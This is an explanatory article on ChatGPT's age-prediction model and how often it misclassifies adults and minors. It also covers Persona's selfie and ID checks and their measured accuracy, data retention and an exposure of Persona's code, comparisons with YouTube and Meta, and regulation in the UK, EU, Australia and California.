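Two far more favorable figures are circulating online: an accuracy of "over 95%" and a precision of 98 percent. Accuracy is the share of all users the system classifies correctly. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to minors, as in the last column of the first table. People who repeat these figures attribute them to OpenAI's help page. Neither figure appears in the version of that page stored in November 2026, or in OpenAI's January announcement. OpenAI sometimes rewrites the page, but the passage jayrtaylor copied from an earlier version doesn't contain them either.

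The accuracy figure would mean less than it seems to, because most users are adults. A system that treated all 900 million users as adults would be right about 800 million of them, or 89 percent, without identifying any minors. If a system missed 12 percent of minors and was exactly 95 percent accurate overall, it would also misclassify 33 million adults as minors.

By contrast, a precision of 98 percent would be extraordinary. To reach it, a system that correctly identified 88 million minors could misflag only about 1.8 million adults, or one in 450. A test with equal numbers of minors and adults could conceivably produce that precision, but the figure wouldn't carry over to ChatGPT. A model that caught 88 percent of minors with 98 percent precision in such a test would misflag about 1.8 percent of adults. Among ChatGPT's users, that is more than 14 million people, and the precision would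 fall to 86 percent.

Unless someone can trace these figures to OpenAI or to a published test, they aren't evidence of how well the system works.

### Trading one error for the other

With the same model, OpenAI can treat fewer adults as minors only by missing more minors, and vice versa. Educated Guesswork illustrates the extreme case with a broken pregnancy test that always comes out positive, which detects every pregnancy but is wrong about everyone who isn't pregnant. An age model that flagged everyone would likewise miss no minors but wrongly flag all 800 million adults.

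Less extreme thresholds involve a more gradual trade. In this table, only the 12 percent comes from reporting, and the other rates are invented.

| Threshold | Missed minors | Misflagged adults |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20% (20 million) | 0.5% (4 million) |
| Medium | 12% (12 million) | 1% (8 million) |
| Low | 6% (6 million) | 5% (40 million) |
| Very low | 3% (3 million) | 10% (80 million) |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium protects 8 million more minors and restricts 4 million more adults. Lowering it from medium to low protects another 6 million minors but restricts another 32 million adults, more than five for each additional minor. The final step restricts about 13 adults for each additional minor.

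Each cut in the threshold misflags more adults per additional minor caught than the one before, because the accounts that look most like a minor's are flagged first. Later cuts bring in accounts that look more like an adult's, and there are a great many of those. Under the cost formula for setting the threshold, lowering it from medium to low is worthwhile only if missing a minor is more than about five times as bad as misflagging an adult. People who care a lot about protecting teenagers could accept that ratio and still reject the final step.

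Rescorla and colleagues similarly argue that no age-check system could keep all minors away from restricted material without also blocking large numbers of adults.

### Which adults are most likely to be affected

OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown of the model's errors by age, country, language or disability, and nobody outside the company seems to have produced one. Any account of which adults are misflagged is therefore an inference from how such systems work.

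Young adults are the adults most likely to be mistaken for minors. Educated Guesswork obtained figures showing this pattern in facial age estimation from Yoti, a company that sells age checks. When Yoti's system accepts only people it estimates to be at least 20, it wrongly rejects more than a third of 18-year-olds but only 0.12 percent of 30-year-olds. People's habits are probably a less reliable sign of their age than their faces are, so ChatGPT's errors should extend further up the age range. They would include some of the teachers, parents and night workers whose use of ChatGPT can resemble a teenager's.

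An average error rate can hide this concentration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model misflags 1 percent of adults overall, and that 18- to 24-year-olds make up a fifth of adult users but account for four-fifths of the mistakes. The model would then misflag one in 25 of these younger adults, but only one in 400 older adults.

Differences between countries and languages are harder to predict. A model trained mainly on data from places where school runs from morning to mid-afternoon could misclassify adults in countries where schools teach in shifts. Software that sorts conversations into topics also tends to work worse in languages with less training data. OpenAI hasn't said which countries it ran its early tests in, or whether it adjusts the model for each country.

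The model may also mistake some disabled adults for minors. Common Sense Media's testers tried to appear 13 partly by saying that they depended on their parents for lifts and permission, as some adults with intellectual disabilities do. An adult who missed years of school through illness may be working through the same worksheets as a 14-year-old. There is no evidence that the model misflags either group unusually often. But both groups are so small that even a very high error rate among them would barely change the overall error rate, so OpenAI would have to check each group separately.

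The adults most likely to be misflagged may also find it hardest to prove their age. About 9 percent of US adults, and more than a third of 18-year-olds, have no valid driver's licence. Face checks can fail people who have facial differences or cover their faces. Educated Guesswork estimates that around 20 percent of American 18-year-olds could pass neither Yoti's face check nor a driver's licence check, assuming that failing one is unrelated to failing the other. Persona's checks may be easier to pass, and it accepts passports and several other documents, but an 18-year-old who looks young and has no ID could have trouble with any of these checks.

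## How an adult corrects a wrong classification

An adult who is placed in the teenage version of ChatGPT can get the adult version back by giving Persona a selfie, an ID or both. A selfie should be enough for most people over 25 where Persona accepts one on its own. Selfies work much less well for people aged 18 to 20, who are also among the adults ChatGPT is most likely to mistake for minors.

### From the email to the adult version

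An adult usually starts the process from OpenAI's email or prompt, but someone who misses both can go to Settings, then Account, then Age. If the account is eligible, selecting "Verify age" there sends the user to Persona.

If Persona asks for a selfie, it has to be a new photo taken with a phone or webcam. Someone who can't take a selfie can use an ID instead. OpenAI lists passports, driver's licences, national identity cards, residency permits and employment authorisation cards as common kinds of ID. The photo of the ID must show the user's full name, date of birth and face, but the user can cover the ID number.

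If Persona confirms that the user is 18 or older, the predictions stop and ChatGPT removes the teen protections, though the removal may take a short time to finish. If the check fails, the protections may stay on. Someone who cancels partway through can try again. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, there is a limit on failed attempts, and anyone who reaches it has to contact support.

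### Who can use the check

When OpenAI launched age prediction in January 2026, it promised that users wrongly placed in the under-18 version would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore their access with a selfie. They could start this process at any time from their settings.

OpenAI warns at the top of its current help page that the availability of age verification "varies by account". It still tells adults that they can verify at any time if an updated prediction moved them out of the adult version, but everyone else has to check whether the option is available. An adult who mistyped their birth year when signing up may therefore be unable to use Persona, because ChatGPT put them in the teenage version based on their stated age rather than a prediction. OpenAI doesn't explain on the page what makes an account ineligible.

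Because of a fault, ChatGPT's iPhone and Android apps have been showing "Verify age" in the settings of accounts that can't use it. OpenAI calls the problem temporary. Until it's fixed, opening the verification page in a web browser is a more reliable way to check whether an account can use the option.

OpenAI has kept its promise that the check would always be available, at least on paper, for the largest group of people it was meant for. It is harder to judge how fast and simple the check is in practice, because OpenAI hasn't published how long it takes or how many adults fail it. The promise that a selfie would be enough has also weakened, since Persona may now ask for an ID as well, as in Italy.

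### Where the check is compulsory

Verification is normally optional, but some countries require users by law to verify their age to keep using ChatGPT. These laws explain at least some of the separate notices with deadlines that OpenAI mentions on its help page.

OpenAI gives the most detail about Italy, where it deactivates accounts that miss the deadline. To recover an account, the user completes a different check run by Stripe, a payments company that also verifies identities. OpenAI emails the outcome, and the ID data is deleted as soon as the process is complete, according to OpenAI's *What happens after I submit my ID for age verification*.

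Passing the Stripe check restores access but doesn't change the age category. An Italian adult who misses the deadline and has been wrongly placed in the teenage version therefore has to prove their age twice, first to Stripe and then to Persona.

### How software estimates age from a selfie

The main difficulty in checking an ID is confirming that it's genuine and belongs to the person using it, while the difficulty with a selfie alone is estimating the person's age accurately.

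Persona describes the process in three steps. Software first checks the lighting, sharpness and size of the face, and prompts the user for a better photo if necessary. A neural network trained on more than a million images then estimates the user's age. Finally, Persona applies rules set by its customer, in this case OpenAI, such as the minimum estimated age required to pass the check and what happens to users below it.

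The usual measure of accuracy is mean absolute error, the average number of years by which estimates are too high or too low. In a benchmark of about 200,000 images, Persona's average error was 1.77 years for people aged 13 to 17 and 2.30 years for those aged 18 to 24. Within the older group, the error ranged from 1.90 years for Black women to 2.86 years for South Asian men. Overall, the error was similar for women (2.38 years) and men (2.23 years).

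An error of about two years matters a great deal when a person is near 18 but hardly at all when they are 40. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Age Estimation Test Report* (2025) describes an independent Australian test that showed the problem near 18. Testers gave Persona's software photos of people whose ages they knew and counted how often its estimate fell on the wrong side of 18.

| Actual age | Judged 18 or older | Judged under 18 |
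|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10% | 90% |
| 16 | 34% | 66% |
| 17 | 53% | 47% |
| 18 | 74% | 26% |
| 19 | 63% | 37% |
| 20 | 75% | 25% |
| 21 | 96% | 4% |
| 25 or older | 100% | 0% |

The software was right about half the time for 17-year-olds. It also rejected more 19-year-olds than 18-year-olds, which probably reflects who was in the sample rather than an effect of age. The figures for 21-year-olds come from only 48 images.

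Paravision, which supplies the age-estimation technology, reports that Persona had the lowest average error in the trial, 1.56 years. Even so, many 17-year-olds look like 19-year-olds, and the testers noted that humans aren't much better at this kind of judgement.

The results also differed by skin tone.

| Skin tone | Average error | Minors judged 18 or older | Adults judged under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
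| Lightest | 1.39 years | 14% | 28% |
| Medium | 1.52 years | 17% | 24% |
| Darkest | 1.95 years | 23% | 10% |

The software was much less likely to mistake adults with darker skin for minors, but it also mistook more of the minors with darker skin for adults, so it was worse at protecting them. Persona describes some of this bias as favouring people with darker skin, which is true only for adults. The software may simply have estimated higher ages for people with darker skin. The exact gaps are uncertain because the darkest group had only 206 images and the mix of ages may have differed between groups.

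### The NIST evaluation

NIST, the US government's standards agency, has published the largest public comparison of age-estimation software. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested software from many companies on about 11 million official photos, including visa pictures, police mugshots and border-crossing photos. NIST has kept adding results since.

In the August 2025 edition of NIST's tests, the average error for 18- to 24-year-olds on photos from immigration offices ranged from 2.2 years for the best software to 5.9 for the worst. Persona and Paravision aren't among the developers in that edition. Persona names NIST as one of its outside evaluators, but NIST tests several kinds of face software, so it may have evaluated Persona on something other than age estimation. The NIST results therefore show what the technology can do in general, not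 how well ChatGPT's check works. NIST also used existing photos, while Persona can ask for a better one.

Accuracy varied with sex and region of birth as well as age. Software from Regula, which had the 2.2-year error, estimated that about 7 percent of 17-year-old women born in East Africa were at least 25. It made the same mistake with 0.3 percent of 17-year-old men born in East Africa and with none of those born in Eastern Europe. Most of the other software also made this mistake more often with women.

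According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, average errors and the gaps between groups were both falling among the latest software entries in May 2026. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in February, ROC's software had set the best results yet for several groups that such systems often handle badly. Its average error was 2.5 years for South Asian women, 2.9 for West African women and 2.5 for West African men. Even an error of 2.5 years is far too large to separate a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

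### Why a 19-year-old may have to look 21

The usual solution is to add a margin, so that the service accepts only people whose estimated age is at least a few years over 18 and asks the rest for stronger evidence, such as an ID. The Australian testers concluded that reliable results need a margin of at least two to three years, and Persona recommends 2.5 to 3.

The table gives a simplified example in which the average error is 1.5 years, overestimates and underestimates are equally common, and the errors follow a bell curve.

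| Estimated age needed to pass | Chance that someone aged 17½ passes | Chance that someone aged 19½ fails |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40% | 21% |
| 20 | 9% | 60% |
| 21 | 3% | 79% |

A three-year margin stops nearly all the 17-year-olds in this example, but also about four in five 19-year-olds. Persona's results in the Australian test were worse than those in the first row for both groups, so the actual trade-off may be less favourable.

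A very wide margin makes the selfie almost useless for young adults. Persona (2024) announced that a certifier had found its software "reliably estimated 98% of 18 year olds as under 25". That result is reassuring for a shop trying to keep alcohol from teenagers, but it means that a service requiring an estimate of at least 25 would reject 98 percent of 18-year-olds trying to prove their age.

Hanaoka and colleagues measured the same trade-off for adults of all ages. With Regula's software, raising the required age from 22 to 25 cut the share of minors who passed from 2.1 to 0.3 percent (an average weighted toward older teenagers). The share of adults who failed rose from 6.9 to 12.6 percent. The adult average counts every age from 18 to 71 equally, so people aged 18 to 24 make up 13 percent of it. The 12.6 percent failure rate is therefore about what one would expect if nearly every adult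 under 25 failed and hardly anyone older did.

OpenAI hasn't published the margin it uses for ChatGPT, if it uses one. With or without one, a 19-year-old who looks 17 would probably fail the selfie check and need an ID. If they don't have an ID, they may have to stay in the teenage version until they look older or OpenAI's prediction changes.

Retaking the selfie might help a little. When one of the NIST researchers filmed himself for a minute, the software's estimates of his age varied considerably from frame to frame, even while he was barely moving. But some errors persist across photos. The researchers also tested almost 2,000 self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina took over more than 20 years, and software tended to overestimate his age by around five years throughout. If someone consistently looks young for their age, the software will underestimate it instead, and taking more selfies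 won't correct that.

Limiting the number of attempts makes sense because each one also gives a minor another chance to pass. Some minors will pass, either because the estimate is wrong or because they deceive the system. Mark Beare of the security company Malwarebytes points out in its *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* (2026) that a teenager who "confirms as an adult" leaves the teenage version entirely. OpenAI then stops predicting their age, so one mistake by Persona can override any number of correct predictions. This is a strong reason to use a margin, provided that young adults who fail have another way to prove their age.

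### Who holds which data

When a user verifies their age through Persona, OpenAI receives and stores a date of birth or an age prediction. TechRadar's January report that Persona "passes back a yes or no result" is therefore wrong, or at least incomplete. Only the selfie and the photo of the ID stay with Persona, which deletes them within seven days of verification.

Knowing a verified 16-year-old's date of birth would help OpenAI move the account to the adult version when the user turns 18. For a verified adult, confirmation that they are over 18 would be enough to remove the protections. An adult who gave a false birth date for privacy may end up giving OpenAI the real one. The help page gives no date for deleting this information and refers users to OpenAI's privacy policy.

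The seven-day limit also has some smaller gaps. OpenAI counts the days from verification, so it isn't clear when they start for someone who fails the check. The limit covers only the ID and the selfie. Persona can also collect IP addresses and device details, and can keep data for up to three years, according to Malwarebytes' *[updated] Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026). Persona told Malwarebytes that its customers control how it handles and deletes data, so how long it keeps ChatGPT users' data depends on OpenAI's instructions.

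This arrangement explains why people find different retention periods online. For example, *We need to talk about org verification*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a Persona policy of destroying face scans once verification is complete or within three years, consistent with the customer's instructions. That post is about a separate check on organisations that use OpenAI's models in their own software. According to the post, Persona also lets its customers retrieve information from a person's ID. If so, OpenAI's promise not to receive IDs from ChatGPT users depends on how OpenAI has set up the service, and users have to trust the company to keep that promise.

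Some users worried that their selfies would help train an AI model. Persona says it never uses images from its customers' checks for training, and that it trains the age estimator on separate images collected with consent.

### The exposed Persona files

On 16 February 2026, three security researchers reported finding 2,456 of Persona's source files on the open internet. The files contained readable code for Persona's front end, the part of the software that runs in a user's browser. They were at a web address that Persona had set up while seeking approval to sell to the US government.

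The code showed that Persona can check much more than age. L33tz reported in *Hackers Expose Age-Verification Software Powering Surveillance Web* that the researchers counted 269 kinds of check. Some compare a person's face with photos of politicians and people on watchlists, and others search for news linking the person to terrorism or espionage. The software can also help financial companies report suspicious activity to the authorities.

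Persona admitted the exposure but disputed how serious it was. Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, wrote in *Post-incident review* that anyone who uses Persona already downloads the same code in a less readable form, and that the test site held no customer data. He said the company took the site down 24 minutes after its security team learned of the report. He blamed an unclear policy and weak safeguards for test systems, and said Persona would now block such files everywhere.

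Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, told Fortune that the 269 checks are options and that a client doesn't necessarily need them all (Gioino, 2026, *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*). This is plausible, since a bank has to investigate its customers in ways that a chatbot company doesn't. But OpenAI's help page mentions only checking the date of birth and matching the selfie to the ID. A full list of the checks OpenAI uses would show which of the 269 apply to ChatGPT users.

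The researchers also found a Persona web address containing the words "openai-watchlistdb", which public records suggest had been running since November 2023. They suspected that OpenAI was screening its users against a watchlist, or even building one. In *the watchers, pt. 2* (Celeste, 2026), one of the researchers published an email exchange with Song and complained that Song's first two messages didn't mention the address.

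The address isn't good evidence that selfies from ChatGPT's age checks go into a watchlist. Its name suggests some kind of screening, but not whom OpenAI was screening or why. The address also predates the launch of age prediction by more than two years, so OpenAI probably created it for another purpose.

Other critics object to Persona's investors, which include Peter Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund. Thiel also co-founded Palantir, which supplies surveillance technology to US immigration authorities. Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, replied that Thiel has no role in running the company and that Persona has no business relationship with Palantir, according to Biometric Update's *Persona pushes back against fears its age assurance tech isn’t secure*. Kim also said Persona wasn't working with any federal agency, though it was pursuing contracts to secure government employees'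 accounts.

In the February exposure, the researchers found code rather than users' documents. A 2025 breach at the chat platform Discord is a better example of what can go wrong. Hackers obtained about 70,000 images of government IDs, many from people appealing against an age decision, through an outside customer-service company rather than Persona or another age-check provider. ChatGPT users who run out of attempts also have to contact support, and OpenAI's seven-day promise covers only what they give to Persona, so it may not cover an ID attached to an email.

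## How similar systems perform and what regulators accept

When the press reported that OpenAI's age model had missed about 12 percent of minors, OpenAI replied that the model performs to industry standards. That claim is hard to check because YouTube and Meta, the best-known companies that infer age from behaviour, give no error rates when they describe their systems. For its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), the UK communications regulator Ofcom examined four unnamed social media services that infer age, and it had serious doubts about how well some of them do it. OpenAI's model could therefore match the rest of the industry's and still miss many teenagers.

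OpenAI may have meant a written standard instead. The international standard for age assurance, ISO/IEC 27566-1, accepts age inference, the usual name for what OpenAI calls age prediction. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Part E* (2025), a report from a government-funded trial in Australia, says that under the standard, companies should show that the method suits its purpose, disclose the kinds of signal they use and, where feasible, let people challenge the result. OpenAI has named its signals, and many adults can challenge a prediction through Persona, but the company hasn't published evidence that the model is accurate.

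### YouTube and Meta

YouTube's system works much like OpenAI's. It estimates age from the kinds of video someone searches for, the categories they watch and the age of the account, regardless of the birth date the user gave. YouTube now applies it in the United States, the UK, Australia, Brazil and the European Economic Area, among other places. If the model estimates that someone is under 18, YouTube blocks age-restricted videos, turns on break and bedtime reminders and stops personalising ads. An adult can reverse the decision with a credit card or government ID.

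For age-restricted videos, YouTube is stricter than OpenAI about users whose age is uncertain. PC Gamer quotes YouTube's rule that only users "inferred or verified as over 18" can watch these videos. Entering an adult birth date isn't enough, so someone whose age YouTube's model hasn't yet inferred presumably can't watch them. YouTube can apply this rule more easily because it can label a video before anyone watches it, while ChatGPT has to judge each conversation as it happens.

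It is unclear whether OpenAI or YouTube has better evidence of its users' ages. Zaman and Garimella's results suggest that ChatGPT conversations reveal somewhat more about age than YouTube searches do, and considerably more than viewing history. But account age can be stronger evidence on older services. One service in Ofcom's study counted an account created before 2012 as a sign that the user was an adult. Even a six-year-old who signed up in 2011 would have been about 20 by the time of the study. No ChatGPT account is old enough to show in this way that its user is an adult.

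Meta's model, which it calls an adult classifier, uses information such as when someone created their account and how they interact with other profiles and content. Before using the model in a new country, Meta checks how it performs there, including on people who joined too recently to have done much. ChatGPT failed to identify Common Sense Media's testers in that situation, so Meta's results for new users would be a useful comparison, but Meta hasn't published them.

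In May 2026 Meta extended its search for teenagers who gave adult birth dates to Instagram in Brazil and 27 EU countries, and to Facebook in the United States. It said the technology had already placed "millions of accounts" in teen protections. That count doesn't measure accuracy, since it could be high because the model finds most teenagers or because it misidentifies many adults.

Meta treats suspected under-13s more severely. Its software looks through profiles for clues such as birthday celebrations and school grades, and in some countries it also scans photos and videos. According to eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* (2026), the visual clues include height and bone structure. Meta later corrected its announcement to say that the software doesn't use biometric data. Meta deactivates a suspected child's account and deletes it unless the owner proves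 their age. An adult mistaken for a 12-year-old could lose their whole account, so Meta has good reason to require stronger evidence than ChatGPT needs to turn on content limits.

| | ChatGPT | YouTube | Meta (teenagers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signals** | Stated age, account age, times of day, usage patterns, general topics | Searches, categories watched, account age | Account creation date, interactions with profiles and content |
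| **Uncertain cases** | "A safer experience", with a prediction taking up to two weeks | No age-restricted videos until YouTube infers or verifies that the user is an adult | No rule given |
| **Proof of age** | Selfie, ID or both | Credit card or government ID, among other options | ID or facial age estimation |
| **Error rate given by the company** | None | None | None |

### What Ofcom found

In December 2025, Ofcom used its legal powers to ask 32 services, nine of them social media services, for information that companies don't publish. Four of the nine relied first on age inference, using models they had built themselves. All four said they could ask for stronger proof of age when the model had low confidence or a user's behaviour didn't match their age. ChatGPT never asked for stronger proof from the testers who kept claiming to be 13.

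Ofcom asked the four services how many users were getting child protections, then compared their figures with its own estimates of how many children used each service. Some services' figures were consistently lower than Ofcom's estimates. Ofcom concluded that some services may have failed to detect "a significant proportion" of their child users, but it did not publish the figures or name those services.

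The comparison is rough and could be wrong in either direction. Ofcom's estimates included people who weren't logged in, while the companies mostly counted accounts, which could produce a gap even if a model made no mistakes. But the companies' totals presumably include adults whom the models mistook for children, and those adults would offset some of the children the models missed. For example, if a service has a million child users and its model flags 700,000 of them along with 300,000 adults, the totals match even though the model missed 30 percent of the children.

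Ofcom's sample contained no chatbots, and most of its data came from before OpenAI launched age prediction. But a regulator could run the same check on ChatGPT by comparing the number of accounts in the teenage version, which OpenAI knows, with survey estimates of how many teenagers use ChatGPT. If the first number were far below the second, OpenAI would need to explain the gap.

The claim that OpenAI performs to industry standards may well be true for now, but it shouldn't reassure parents much, given what Ofcom found.

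### When error rates are comparable

If YouTube announced that it missed 20 percent of minors, this wouldn't show that OpenAI's model was better unless four things also matched.

A rate for finding children under 13 can't be compared with a rate for finding everyone under 18, because telling a 12-year-old from a 30-year-old is much easier than telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

Miss rates are also comparable only if the services have similar users. Suppose a model misses 5 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds and 30 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds. It would miss about 11 percent of minors on a service where three-quarters of them are in the younger group, and about 24 percent where three-quarters are in the older group. The comparison also depends on whether a company counts minors who gave their real age, as OpenAI may have done for its 12 percent figure.

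A company can make its rate of missed minors as low as it likes by setting the threshold to restrict more adults, so any comparison between systems needs both that rate and the rate of adults wrongly restricted.

The last is observation time. If a model has found half the minors after a week and 88 percent after three months, two companies using identical software could honestly report miss rates of 50 percent and 12 percent.

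### The Australian trial

Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial, which tested Persona's facial age estimation, also reported on age inference in August 2025. It concluded that inference "can be done in Australia" and faced no substantial technological limitations. However, the trial used a much weaker method to assess inference than to assess facial age estimation, which limits how much this finding supports OpenAI's approach.

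The Age Assurance Technology Trial's testers assessed inference systems only by reviewing documents, websites and interviews from nine providers. They didn't try the systems or measure their accuracy, and the accuracy criterion in the report is labelled "as claimed". The *Part E* summary on the trial's website nevertheless credits some systems with "high reliability in controlled and real-world scenarios", but the full report doesn't contain tests that would support this. According to the website, one product, MyMahi, was also included in the inference volume by mistake, since it reads birth dates from school records rather than inferring age.

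John Pane, who chairs the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025 over concerns about its preliminary report. His group said that some of the trial's claims were more favorable to the technology than the evidence supported. That criticism seems fair, at least for age inference.

The report ranks facts with a legal link to age as the best signals. One example is being on the electoral roll, which requires an Australian to be at least 18. School enrolment is a weaker signal but still good. The Age Check Certification Scheme treated general browsing and app preferences with caution, and gave a preteen's slang as an example of a low-confidence clue. Providers typically used account activity only in combination with other signals or for early screening.

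Most of ChatGPT's known signals belong at the weak end of this ranking. A question about Year 9 chemistry suggests that someone is in Year 9, but it is weaker evidence than an enrolment record. OpenAI says a prediction can take two weeks, while most of the providers' real-time systems could return a result in under five seconds, possibly because looking up a fact is faster than waiting for a pattern of behaviour to appear.

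Some providers ignored any estimate between about 17½ and 18½ and asked for a stronger check instead. The report also warns that continuous monitoring of accounts can turn into profiling. Both points are relevant to ChatGPT, whose model keeps re-estimating the ages of people whom OpenAI may never ask for proof.

The trial assessed technology but didn't decide which methods comply with Australian law. Its favourable findings are not an approval of the technology's use in AI chatbots, which Australia regulates separately from social media.

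### UK law

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, some services must use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children away from pornography and from content about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Ofcom's guidance lists seven methods that can meet that standard. Age inference isn't among them, but facial age estimation and matching a person to a photo ID are, so Persona's checks are of a kind that Ofcom accepts.

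Ofcom left inference off its list because it had too little evidence and doubted that the method worked, but the list isn't exhaustive and Ofcom hasn't banned inference. In July 2026 it told services using inference to switch to a listed method or add one, unless they could show with reliable evidence that their own system was highly effective.

OpenAI already supplements its model with Persona, but mainly for people the model has flagged, so this doesn't help identify minors the model has missed. Ofcom also expects services that rely on inference to protect everyone they haven't yet determined to be an adult, including users who gave an adult birth date. OpenAI would have to show that the weaker protections it applies while a prediction is pending are strong enough.

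However, the duty may not apply to ChatGPT. It covers pornography services and "user-to-user" services, where people see what other users have posted. Most ChatGPT conversations involve no other user. The Act also covers search services, which could include ChatGPT's web search, but it doesn't require them to use highly effective age assurance. Ofcom's position is therefore evidence of what a sceptical regulator would want from OpenAI, not that the company is breaking UK law.

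### EU law

The European Union has partly brought ChatGPT under its strictest rules for online services. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had until the end of November to comply, according to Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026).

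*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks of ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users, undergo independent audits and give outsiders access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many questions about the designation to be answered only as the Commission starts supervising. One is how far these duties apply to conversations that don't use web search, such as one in which a teenager talks about self-harm.

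The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) is the most detailed EU text on age checks. It is addressed to online platforms, which store what users provide and make it public. The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as platforms but ChatGPT as a search engine, so the guidelines don't directly govern ChatGPT's designated service. The Commission also warns large search engines that following the guidelines may not be enough to meet their obligations.

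The guidelines are still the best indication of what the Commission considers acceptable. They allow age estimation, a term broad enough to include inference from behaviour, where the risk to minors is medium and less restrictive measures are not enough. For high risks, including any pornography, the Commission wants age verification. OpenAI's age prediction might therefore be acceptable for ordinary ChatGPT but would be a poor basis for adult mode.

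The Commission sets conditions on age estimation even for medium risks. An independent third party should provide the estimate, or the company should have its own system independently audited, notably for security and data protection. Users should have a choice of methods and a way to complain about mistakes. Companies should also publish an overview of performance measures such as false positive and false negative rates. OpenAI offers a way to correct mistakes, but it falls well short on transparency because it publishes neither error rate.

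The Commission gives an invented social network as an example of poor practice. The network enforces a minimum age of 13 with its own model, which is accurate to within two years. The Commission rejects this because many children under 13 would get in and many who are old enough would be shut out. ChatGPT's model has a similar problem around 18, but the consequences are milder because a misclassified user gets the wrong version of ChatGPT rather than no access.

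The Commission also says that a less accurate method isn't necessarily less intrusive, because it may process more personal data than an accurate one. This concern applies particularly to behavioural systems. ChatGPT's model may analyse months of activity and still be uncertain about a user's age, which an ID could confirm in minutes, although the model does spare most adults from showing ID.

### California's companion chatbot law

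California's SB 243 has regulated companion chatbots since 1 January 2026. Companies must remind users that they are talking to a machine, and *Gavin Newsom signs law to regulate AI, protect kids and teens* (Nguyễn, 2025) reports that minors must get the reminder every three hours. According to TechInformed, companies also need a protocol for conversations about self-harm, and users who can show that a violation injured them can sue.

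The law gives companies duties towards minors but doesn't specify how to identify them, so OpenAI could use age prediction to do so. A minor the model failed to identify might not get the reminders due every three hours. If that minor came to harm, a court might have to decide whether OpenAI was responsible.

According to O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025), the law applies to anyone who makes a "companion chatbot" available to a user in California. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general-purpose assistant, but the Raines' complaint describes a teenager who came to treat it as his closest confidant. OpenAI would therefore be taking a risk if it assumed that the law doesn't apply.

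### Age signals from devices

A second California law could give OpenAI evidence about a new user's age on the first day, which its model badly needs. From 2027, the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) will let a parent setting up a child's phone or computer record the child's age on it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026), the operating system or app store then sends apps one of four age brackets (under 13, 13 to 16, 16 to 18, or at least 18) without identifying the user.

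App developers will have to request this signal when someone downloads and opens an app, according to CalMatters. The California Legislature's *AB 1043* analysis adds that developers must use the signal to comply with the law and face a penalty of up to $7,500 per affected child for an intentional violation. These duties should apply to the ChatGPT app, but it is less certain whether they apply to ChatGPT in a web browser. EFF's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026) criticised a draft amendment that would have extended age signals to browsers and websites, arguing that it would add to the law's harm to free speech and privacy.

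The signal doesn't prove a user's age. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* points out that the law relies on self-reported ages, so a teenager who sets up their own phone can enter a false age, just as they did on ChatGPT. The signal helps when a parent sets up the phone, because the parent has less reason to lie.

The odds method from the earlier example shows how much a device's age signal could help. Suppose, using invented numbers, that among users who gave ChatGPT an adult age, devices report 60 percent of minors but only 1 percent of adults as under 18. A report of "under 18" then multiplies the odds that the user is a minor by 60, and a report of "18 or over" multiplies them by 40/99, or about 0.4. This calculation assumes that every device sends a signal and that the signal is independent of the user's habits.

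| Account with an adult birth date | No device signal | Device reports under 18 | Device reports 18 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, with no history | 5% | 75% | 2% |
| After weeks of after-school homework questions | 37.5% | 97% | 19.5% |

With a threshold of 20 percent, a report of "under 18" would move the new account into the teenage version without a two-week wait. A report of "18 or over" is much weaker evidence, but it would still pull the homework account just below the threshold, so a teenager who had entered a false age in both ChatGPT and their phone would get the adult version.

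The IEEE Standards Association's *California's Online Age Verification Bill* notes that the bill may change when a business has "actual knowledge" of a user's age under privacy law. OpenAI might then have to act on a device's signal that its user is 14, even if everything else about the account suggests a 40-year-old. Some adults who borrow a child's tablet would therefore get the teenage version by mistake.

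Meta wants a stronger arrangement, in which the law requires app stores to verify users' ages and pass them on to apps. It argues that one central check would protect privacy better than a separate one in every app. This would also benefit Meta by moving much of the work and the blame to the companies that run the app stores, but the argument has some merit. A teenager would go through one check instead of dozens, though a mistake in it would affect every app they use.

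Every EU member state has to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and people can use these wallets to prove only that they are over a certain age. If OpenAI accepted them, an adult wrongly flagged as a minor could get the adult version of ChatGPT back without taking a selfie or revealing their date of birth.
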